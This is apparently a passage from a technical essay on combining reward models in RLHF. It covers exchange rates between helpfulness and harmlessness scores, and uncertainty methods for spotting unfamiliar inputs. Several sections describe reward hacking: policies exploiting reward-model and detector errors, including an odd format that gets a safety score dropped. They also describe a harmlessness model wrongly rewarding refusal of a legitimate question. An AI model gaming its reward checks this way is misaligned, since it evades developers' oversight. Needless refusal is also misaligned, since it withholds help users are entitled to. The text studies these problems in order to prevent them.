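Normalisation has the same limit. It can give the dose and spelling scores equal influence over the policy, but it does not make a unit of approval from one pool equal in value to a unit from the other. Equal influence is a choice of weights, and often an arbitrary one. Normalisation mainly helps by making the developer's weights more stable. If safety should have ten times the influence of spelling, a weight of 10 on the normalised safety score will still give roughly that ratio after the developer retrains the spelling model for twice as long. The developer needs other information to choose the 10, because they cannot infer from comparisons how much people have at stake.

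Within each pool, annotators could mark a response as slightly or much better, or rate each one from 1 to 5. This would help separate a weak preference that everyone shares from a strong one. Xu and colleagues used a similar distinction to train their medical reward models. Adding ratings need not make a model worse at predicting choices. Zhang and colleagues prove that a small error in predicted ratings also limits the error in predicted preferences. But two pools may use the same scale differently, since "much better" from someone checking spelling does not mean the same thing as "much better" from someone checking doses.

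Trade-off questions address the exchange rate directly. The developer shows people two responses, one of which is better on one component and worse on the other, and asks which they would choose overall. With $\Delta h$ and $\Delta s$ as the differences in helpfulness and harmlessness scores, the developer can fit

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(a\,\Delta h + b\,\Delta s)$$

and use $b/a$ as the weight on harmlessness. In the medicine example, an even split between the detailed and brief answers would imply a weight of 0.53. Less consistent annotators lower $a$ and $b$ in the same proportion, so their inconsistency largely cancels out of the ratio. The fit also absorbs any difference in units between the two components. However, people agree less on overall preferences than on a single quality, as Dai and colleagues found, so this would take more judgements. The ratio also applies only to the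 people who answered and to prompts like the ones they saw.

Shared anchor responses, which every pool judges, could keep such an exchange rate from drifting. One anchor fixes only the zero point of each scale. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) sets one reference rating at zero in each of its Bradley-Terry fits, but warns that ratings from separate fits still "cannot simply be subtracted". Two anchors, one poor and one good, also fix the unit. Suppose the anchors score −1 and 3 on one component and 0 and 10 on another. A new response that scores 2 and 5 is three-quarters of the way up the first scale and halfway up the second, and those positions stay the same if retraining stretches or shifts either component's scores evenly.

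The offsets differ between prompts, so a developer would need anchors for each prompt or a reliable way to predict the anchors' scores. The difference between poor and good may also matter far more on one component than on the other. The developer could ask people the trade-off questions about the anchors themselves to learn how much of one difference they would give up for the other. The developer could keep using the answer after retraining a component.

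## Detecting when a reward model is scoring unfamiliar input

A common scale and a well-chosen exchange rate don't help if a component's score is meaningless for the prompt. A reward model returns a number for any text, including a shopping list or a poem in a language missing from its training data. The refusal's harmlessness score of 4.0 in the medicine example may have just as little basis. If the developer could measure how well the training data supports each score, they could lower the component's weight only where that support is weak.

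### Too little data or a divided pool

Such a measure must separate epistemic uncertainty from disagreement among annotators. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, gives a standard way to split the two. Let $Y$ be 1 if an annotator prefers the first of two responses and 0 otherwise, and let $\theta$ be the parameters of the reward model, which limited data leaves uncertain. Then

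$$\mathrm{Var}[Y] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big(\mathrm{Var}[Y\mid\theta]\big)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Suppose ten equally plausible reward models all predict that annotators will split 50:50 between two responses. The total variance is 0.25, and all of it comes from disagreement among annotators. If five of the models instead predict that 90 percent will prefer the first response and the other five predict 10 percent, the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is epistemic, meaning it comes from uncertainty about which models are right. Collecting more comparisons would resolve that uncertainty in the second case but would change little in the first.

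Epistemic uncertainty is a reason to lower a component's weight, because the score may misrepresent the component's own annotator pool, but disagreement within the pool is not, because a score can represent it accurately. In principle, the Bradley-Terry model already gives two responses similar scores when annotators are split between them, so lowering the weight as well would count the disagreement twice. Zhang and colleagues found that trained models often score such responses far apart, but that is a reason to correct the score differences rather than lower the weight.

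*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) estimates model uncertainty from the spread of an ensemble's value estimates and annotator disagreement from the variation among several people's ratings of the same action, then uses both to discount the score. Discounting for disagreement makes sense if, as the paper assumes, the ratings are noisy measurements of a single standard. If people want different things, it lowers a response's score because they disagree about it.

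### Ensembles and predicted spreads

The most common signal is the spread of scores across an ensemble of reward models. Training several full reward models takes a lot of compute, so *RewardUQ* tests three versions that need less. One trains 20 small output networks on top of a single frozen language model. Another trains eight sets of low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the weights throughout the network. The third trains one network and scores each response 20 times, randomly switching off part of its final internal state each time. The 20 output networks all use the same internal features, so they will probably give similar scores to an unfamiliar input if the frozen model represents it much like a familiar one.

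A single network can also predict its own spread. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, propose a method called PURM, which outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, much as distributional preference learning does. The probability of preferring $y_1$ is the average of the sigmoid over the possible score differences:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \int \sigma(z)\,\mathcal{N}\big(z;\ \mu_1-\mu_2,\ s_1^2+s_2^2\big)\,dz$$

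Suppose the response that annotators chose has a mean score 2 points higher than the other response. The model gives their choice a probability of 0.88 if the score difference has no spread and 0.77 if its standard deviation is 2. If the chosen response's mean is instead 2 points lower, the same spread raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.23. Training therefore narrows the spread where the model ranks pairs correctly and widens it where the model is often wrong. But the model learns the spread from its errors on the training comparisons, and nothing in the loss makes the spread widen on text unlike those comparisons.

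Sun and colleagues do not use $s$ directly as the measure of uncertainty. They calculate how much a response's score distribution overlaps with those of other responses:

$$\mathrm{BC} = \sqrt{\frac{2s_1s_2}{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(s_1^2+s_2^2)}\right)$$

PURM measures a response's uncertainty $u$ as its average overlap with many others. One experiment compared this measure with the spread of an ordinary ensemble of five reward models, using the chat part of RewardBench as familiar input and five unfamiliar datasets: two of maths, one of legal questions, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. The ensemble gave similar uncertainty on all six datasets, while PURM's uncertainty was clearly lower on chat than on the rest.

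The ensemble result is a reason for caution about relying on ensemble spread, but the PURM result is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues measured a dataset's uncertainty by the overlap among its own responses. A set of maths answers with similar scores would therefore look more uncertain than a varied set of chat replies, even if the model predicted the same $s$ for every response. PURM's uncertainty also rose as they reversed more of the training labels, up to about half, then fell. It responds to noisy labels as well as to unfamiliar text, so a developer can't tell from a high value which is the cause.

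They also trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on HH-RLHF prompts, subtracting $10u$ from each score. At its best, the policy beat GPT-4o's responses 54.7 percent of the time, compared with 49.1 percent for a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and 50.3 percent for the best ensemble rule. It peaked after 960 steps, compared with 640 for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. Subtracting a multiple of $s$ instead of $u$ worked less well.

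It isn't clear that the gain came from detecting unfamiliar input. During training, the method compares each response with those the policy has recently written, not with the reward model's training data. A response with an extreme score overlaps with few others, so the method treats it as certain. If every $s$ is 1 and the other responses have means of 0, a response with a mean of 1 loses 8.8 points to the penalty, while one with a mean of 4 or −4 loses only 1.4. The response at −4 therefore ends up with a higher reward than an average response, which loses 10. How often anything like this happens depends on the spreads the model predicts, but over-optimisation produces very high scores, which are among those the penalty reduces least.

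### A Bayesian last layer

Another approach asks how much the training data says about each of the network's internal features. Suppose the score is $\theta^\top z$, where $z$ is the list of features for a prompt and response and $\theta$ is the list of weights in the last layer. If the developer starts with a normal prior on $\theta$ and updates it on the comparisons, the remaining uncertainty about the score is approximately

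$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum (z_c - z_r)(z_c - z_r)^\top$$

The sum runs over the training comparisons, $z_c$ and $z_r$ are the features of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior. $H$ measures how often and by how much the two responses differed in each direction.

With two features, suppose

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

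With $\lambda = 1$, this could come from 99 comparisons in which the responses differed by one unit on the first feature and not at all on the second. An input along the first feature has $z = (1, 0)$ and $u = \sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$. An input along the second has $z = (0, 1)$ and $u = 1$. The second input is ten times as uncertain because only the prior restricts the second weight. One more comparison, with responses that differ by one unit on the second feature, would lower its $u$ from 1 to 0.71.

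*RewardUQ* tests this simple version. A fuller version gives more weight to comparisons where the model scores the two responses similarly, but it takes more computation to update. In the simple version, the labels do not enter $H$, so disagreement among annotators cannot raise $u$, which measures only coverage.

When reward models are combined, the formula can understate the uncertainty of a comparison on an unfamiliar topic. Responses to the same prompt share the features that describe its topic, and these cancel in $z_c - z_r$, just as the offset $C(x)$ cancels in the loss. Suppose the second feature represents a topic, and two responses have features $(1, 5)$ and $(0, 5)$. Each has a $u$ of about 5, but the uncertainty about the difference between their scores, which decides the ranking, is only 0.1. The smaller figure is right if the first feature matters in the same way on the new topic,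 but it may not for the medicine question. The harmlessness model's data contains many comparisons decided by whether the reply refuses, so the difference between refusing and answering would look well covered, even though the preference for refusing came from a different kind of prompt. A developer could calculate both figures and treat a large gap between them as a sign that the prompt is unfamiliar but the contrast between the responses is familiar.

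Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive a confidence interval of the same general form when annotators differ. In their model, annotator $i$ prefers $y_1$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(a_i\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\big)$$

where $a_i$ depends on traits such as age, education and experience with language models. A larger $a_i$ means more reliable choices. They fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM. Two film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472, but the 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so the data could not separate them.

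Best-of-$n$ selection then picked the response with the highest lower bound instead of the highest score. Across four selection rules and five values of $n$, a separate reward model scored the responses chosen this way higher in 17 of 20 cases. For plain best-of-$n$, the improvement was between 0.7 and 2.2 percent. The intervals help avoid overconfident rankings, but the model assumes that all annotators share one standard and differ only in how reliably they apply it. A group with a consistent minority taste would get a low or even negative $a_i$, and the method would treat its members as poor judges.

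### How the methods compare

*RewardUQ* compares the Bayesian layer with the three cheaper ensembles. Each method gives a response a score and an interval around it, and the comparison counts a prediction as confident when the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. The main measure rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

$$\mathrm{RS} = \frac{c}{w + 0.2(1-w)} - \frac{e}{(1-w) + 0.2w}$$

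where $w$ is the share of pairs ranked correctly, $c$ is the share ranked correctly with confidence and $e$ is the share ranked wrongly with confidence. A model that is right on 80 percent of pairs, with $c$ at 60 percent and $e$ at 5 percent, scores 0.58.

The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and the mixture for the Tulu 3 model (273,000). They started from general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork-Reward-V2 models with up to 8 billion, and tested every method on RewardBench.

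The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but did worse than the 20 output networks after training on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered most. Methods that keep the network frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. With a general model, they did worse than methods that adjust the network. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

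The Bayesian layer is therefore a sensible first choice for a developer who already has a good reward model, and it requires only one extra matrix. But its $H$ includes only the new comparisons. The Skywork models had already learned from 26 million others, so $u$ can be high on kinds of input the network has seen often. The test also measured whether confidence correlated with correctness on a mixed benchmark, not whether uncertainty rose on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers trained no policy, so the results do not show how reliable any of the signals remain when a policy is optimised against the reward model.

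### Distance in the network's internal features

A more direct signal is the distance between a response's internal features and those of a reference set. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much the reference set varies in each direction:

$$D = \sqrt{(z-m)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-m)}$$

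Here $m$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the reference features. A response 2 units from the mean is at distance 0.5 in a direction where the standard deviation is 4, but at distance 4 where the standard deviation is 0.5. If the features follow a normal distribution, the developer can convert the distance into the probability that a reference response lies at least that far from the mean. With two features, this probability is about 3 in 10,000 at distance 4. The method flags any response whose probability is below 1 percent and tracks the share of flagged responses during training.

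Miao and colleagues measure this distance in InfoRM, a modified reward model that passes its features through a compressed layer. Training penalises that layer for keeping information that doesn't help to predict preferences. They trained policies from four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4 label the responses that showed signs of over-optimisation, such as excessive caution or repetition. Across 15 datasets, these responses were consistently far from the reference set in the compressed layer. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply.

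The choice of features and distance measure mattered. In an ordinary reward model, the outliers were scattered and did not reliably match the responses that GPT-4 had labelled. Even in the compressed layer, neither straight-line distance nor the angle between feature vectors separated the bad responses from the good ones. A developer therefore can't assume the detector will work with an existing reward model or a different distance measure.

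InfoRM's reference set is also the wrong one for deciding when to ignore a component, because it consists of responses from the starting policy. The distance therefore measures how far the policy has moved, not how far the input is from the reward model's training data. If the starting policy already refuses questions about old medicine, those refusals look normal. The developer could instead use each component's training responses as the reference set, but Miao and colleagues did not test that.

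### Why good calibration is not enough

A reward model's confidence can look well calibrated on average and still be badly calibrated on unfamiliar prompts, where the developer needs a warning. Suppose a model implies 80 percent confidence on every pair. It is right 80 percent of the time on familiar prompts, which make up nine-tenths of the test, and 55 percent of the time on unfamiliar ones. Its overall accuracy is 77.5 percent, so its calibration error across the whole test is only 2.5 points, but its confidence on unfamiliar prompts is 25 points too high.

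LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) found that calibration and accuracy diverged in a real model in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took a small reward model trained partly on English summaries and machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They also tried to detect the translated text from the two reward scores alone, using $-\log(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2})$. The last column gives the detector's AUROC, which would be 0.50 for random guessing.

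| What they translated | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5 points | – |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8 points | 0.63 |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0 points | 0.73 |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8 points | 0.77 |

Translating the prompts lowered accuracy but improved calibration, so a developer who monitored only calibration would have missed the drop in accuracy. Unfamiliar prompts were also harder to detect than unfamiliar responses, which is a problem for weights that vary by prompt because they depend on detecting unfamiliar prompts. Part of the difficulty is that the detector's output depends on score offsets that the comparison loss does not determine. Adding 10 to both scores lowers the output by 10 without changing any preference.

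### High scores on familiar-looking text

Optimisation makes detection harder because a policy gains most from responses that score too high and go undetected. If the developer subtracts a penalty for unfamiliarity, training favours responses that exploit errors in the detector as well as in the reward model. The shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found, such as the excess of lists, occurred in ordinary text.

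Fein and colleagues found that ordinary text can also get high scores by resembling the style of particular language models. They measured how typical each of 4,800 responses was of each of ten language models, compared with the other nine, and correlated this with the scores from their five reward models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some language models' styles. They warn that training could favour familiar phrasing over quality. A detector based on familiarity would not flag such responses.

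Signals can also conflict. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy with different limits on how far it could move from its starting point, then optimised each against an ensemble of three reward models. Responses from the most restricted version were closest to the reward models' training data in feature space, yet the ensemble disagreed about them most. A distance detector would have rated these responses the most familiar, while a penalty for ensemble disagreement would have reduced their scores the most. The evidence is weak, since three settings fall into any given order by chance one time in six, and the average disagreement rose only from 1.80 to 2.09. The paper also reports that over-optimisation was worst for the most restricted version, but the measure it used was negative for most of training.

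### An unfamiliar standard looks the same

All these detectors use only the text or the scores, so they miss a change in the people whose preferences count. Suppose a developer trains a helpfulness model on ratings from workers who like detail, then deploys the policy to users who want brevity. The prompts and responses could be identical to those in the training data. The Bayesian layer would indicate good coverage, a distance detector would find nothing unusual, and the members of an ensemble trained on the original workers' ratings would agree on scores that are wrong for the new users.

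Detecting this takes new judgements. If a component predicts 75 percent of its own pool's choices, it should match about 37 or 38 of 50 choices from a new pool with the same standard. Matching only 25 would be about four standard errors below that. A smaller fall, from 75 to 65 percent, would take about 200 judgements to detect with much confidence. Several people should judge some of the same pairs, because a new pool that is merely less consistent would also lower the match rate. The check needs far fewer judgements than the tens of thousands of comparisons used to train a typical reward model, so a developer could repeat it for each new group of users.

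### What to do when a component raises an alarm

The developer still has to decide how to respond to a flag. Suppose a detector flags the harmlessness model in the medicine example because the question is unlike that model's training prompts. The table shows the combined scores under four policies, all starting from equal weights.

| Treatment of the harmlessness score | Detailed answer | Brief answer | Refusal |
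|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm | 1.00 | 1.70 | **3.00** |
| Halve its weight | **1.50** | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Drop it | **2.00** | 1.20 | −1.00 |
| Cap it at the brief answer's score | 1.00 | **1.70** | −0.50 |

The simplest option is to drop the component, which is suitable when its score is close to noise. The developer should drop it for every response to the prompt, not just some of them. Otherwise some totals include the component's offset $C(x)$ and others do not, which makes comparisons between them arbitrary.

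Dropping a safety model's score when the input looks unfamiliar is risky because unfamiliar inputs include new kinds of attack, where a safety check may matter most. Dropping the score also gives the policy a way to avoid the check. Suppose a harmful response scores 2 for helpfulness and −5 for harmlessness, for a total of −3. If the policy finds an odd format that gets the response flagged as unfamiliar, the harmlessness score is dropped and the total rises to 2. Training would then favor the odd format by 5 points.

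Reducing the weight is less abrupt. If true score differences typically have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the measured difference has an error of $u$, the best estimate under normal assumptions multiplies the difference by

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+u^2}$$

With $\tau = 1$, a $u$ of 0.1 leaves 99 percent of the difference and a $u$ of 1 leaves half. This works well for a helpfulness or style score, where errors in either direction are about equally harmful. For a safety score, it has a milder form of the same problem as dropping, because it shrinks warnings as well as undeserved credit.

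A third option is to fall back on a reference response. In the last row of the table, a flagged harmlessness model can still lower a response's score relative to the brief answer but can't raise it. The refusal loses its doubtful 3.5-point advantage, while the detailed answer keeps its penalty. This seems the safest default for a safety component, though it also keeps the penalty on good answers that the model wrongly marks down. The reference must also be acceptable for the prompt. If it were a refusal, the cap would leave the refusal's score of 4.0 unchanged. A developer could instead refer flagged cases to a stronger judge, as in the system that sends uncertain pairs to a more expensive language model, though that judge may also be unreliable on some inputs.

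Asking people is the only way to respond to a flag that adds information about what they want. It is too slow to do for every model output during training, so the developer would have to collect flagged prompts and send a sample to the relevant annotator pool between rounds. The Bayesian layer can help choose the sample. In the two-feature example, 99 comparisons that each differ by one unit on the second feature would reduce its $u$ from 1 to 0.1. If the harmlessness model flagged the prompt, annotators should judge harmlessness, because a general preference would not correct that model. The sample should also include some unflagged prompts, because shared errors and a changed standard could otherwise go unnoticed there.
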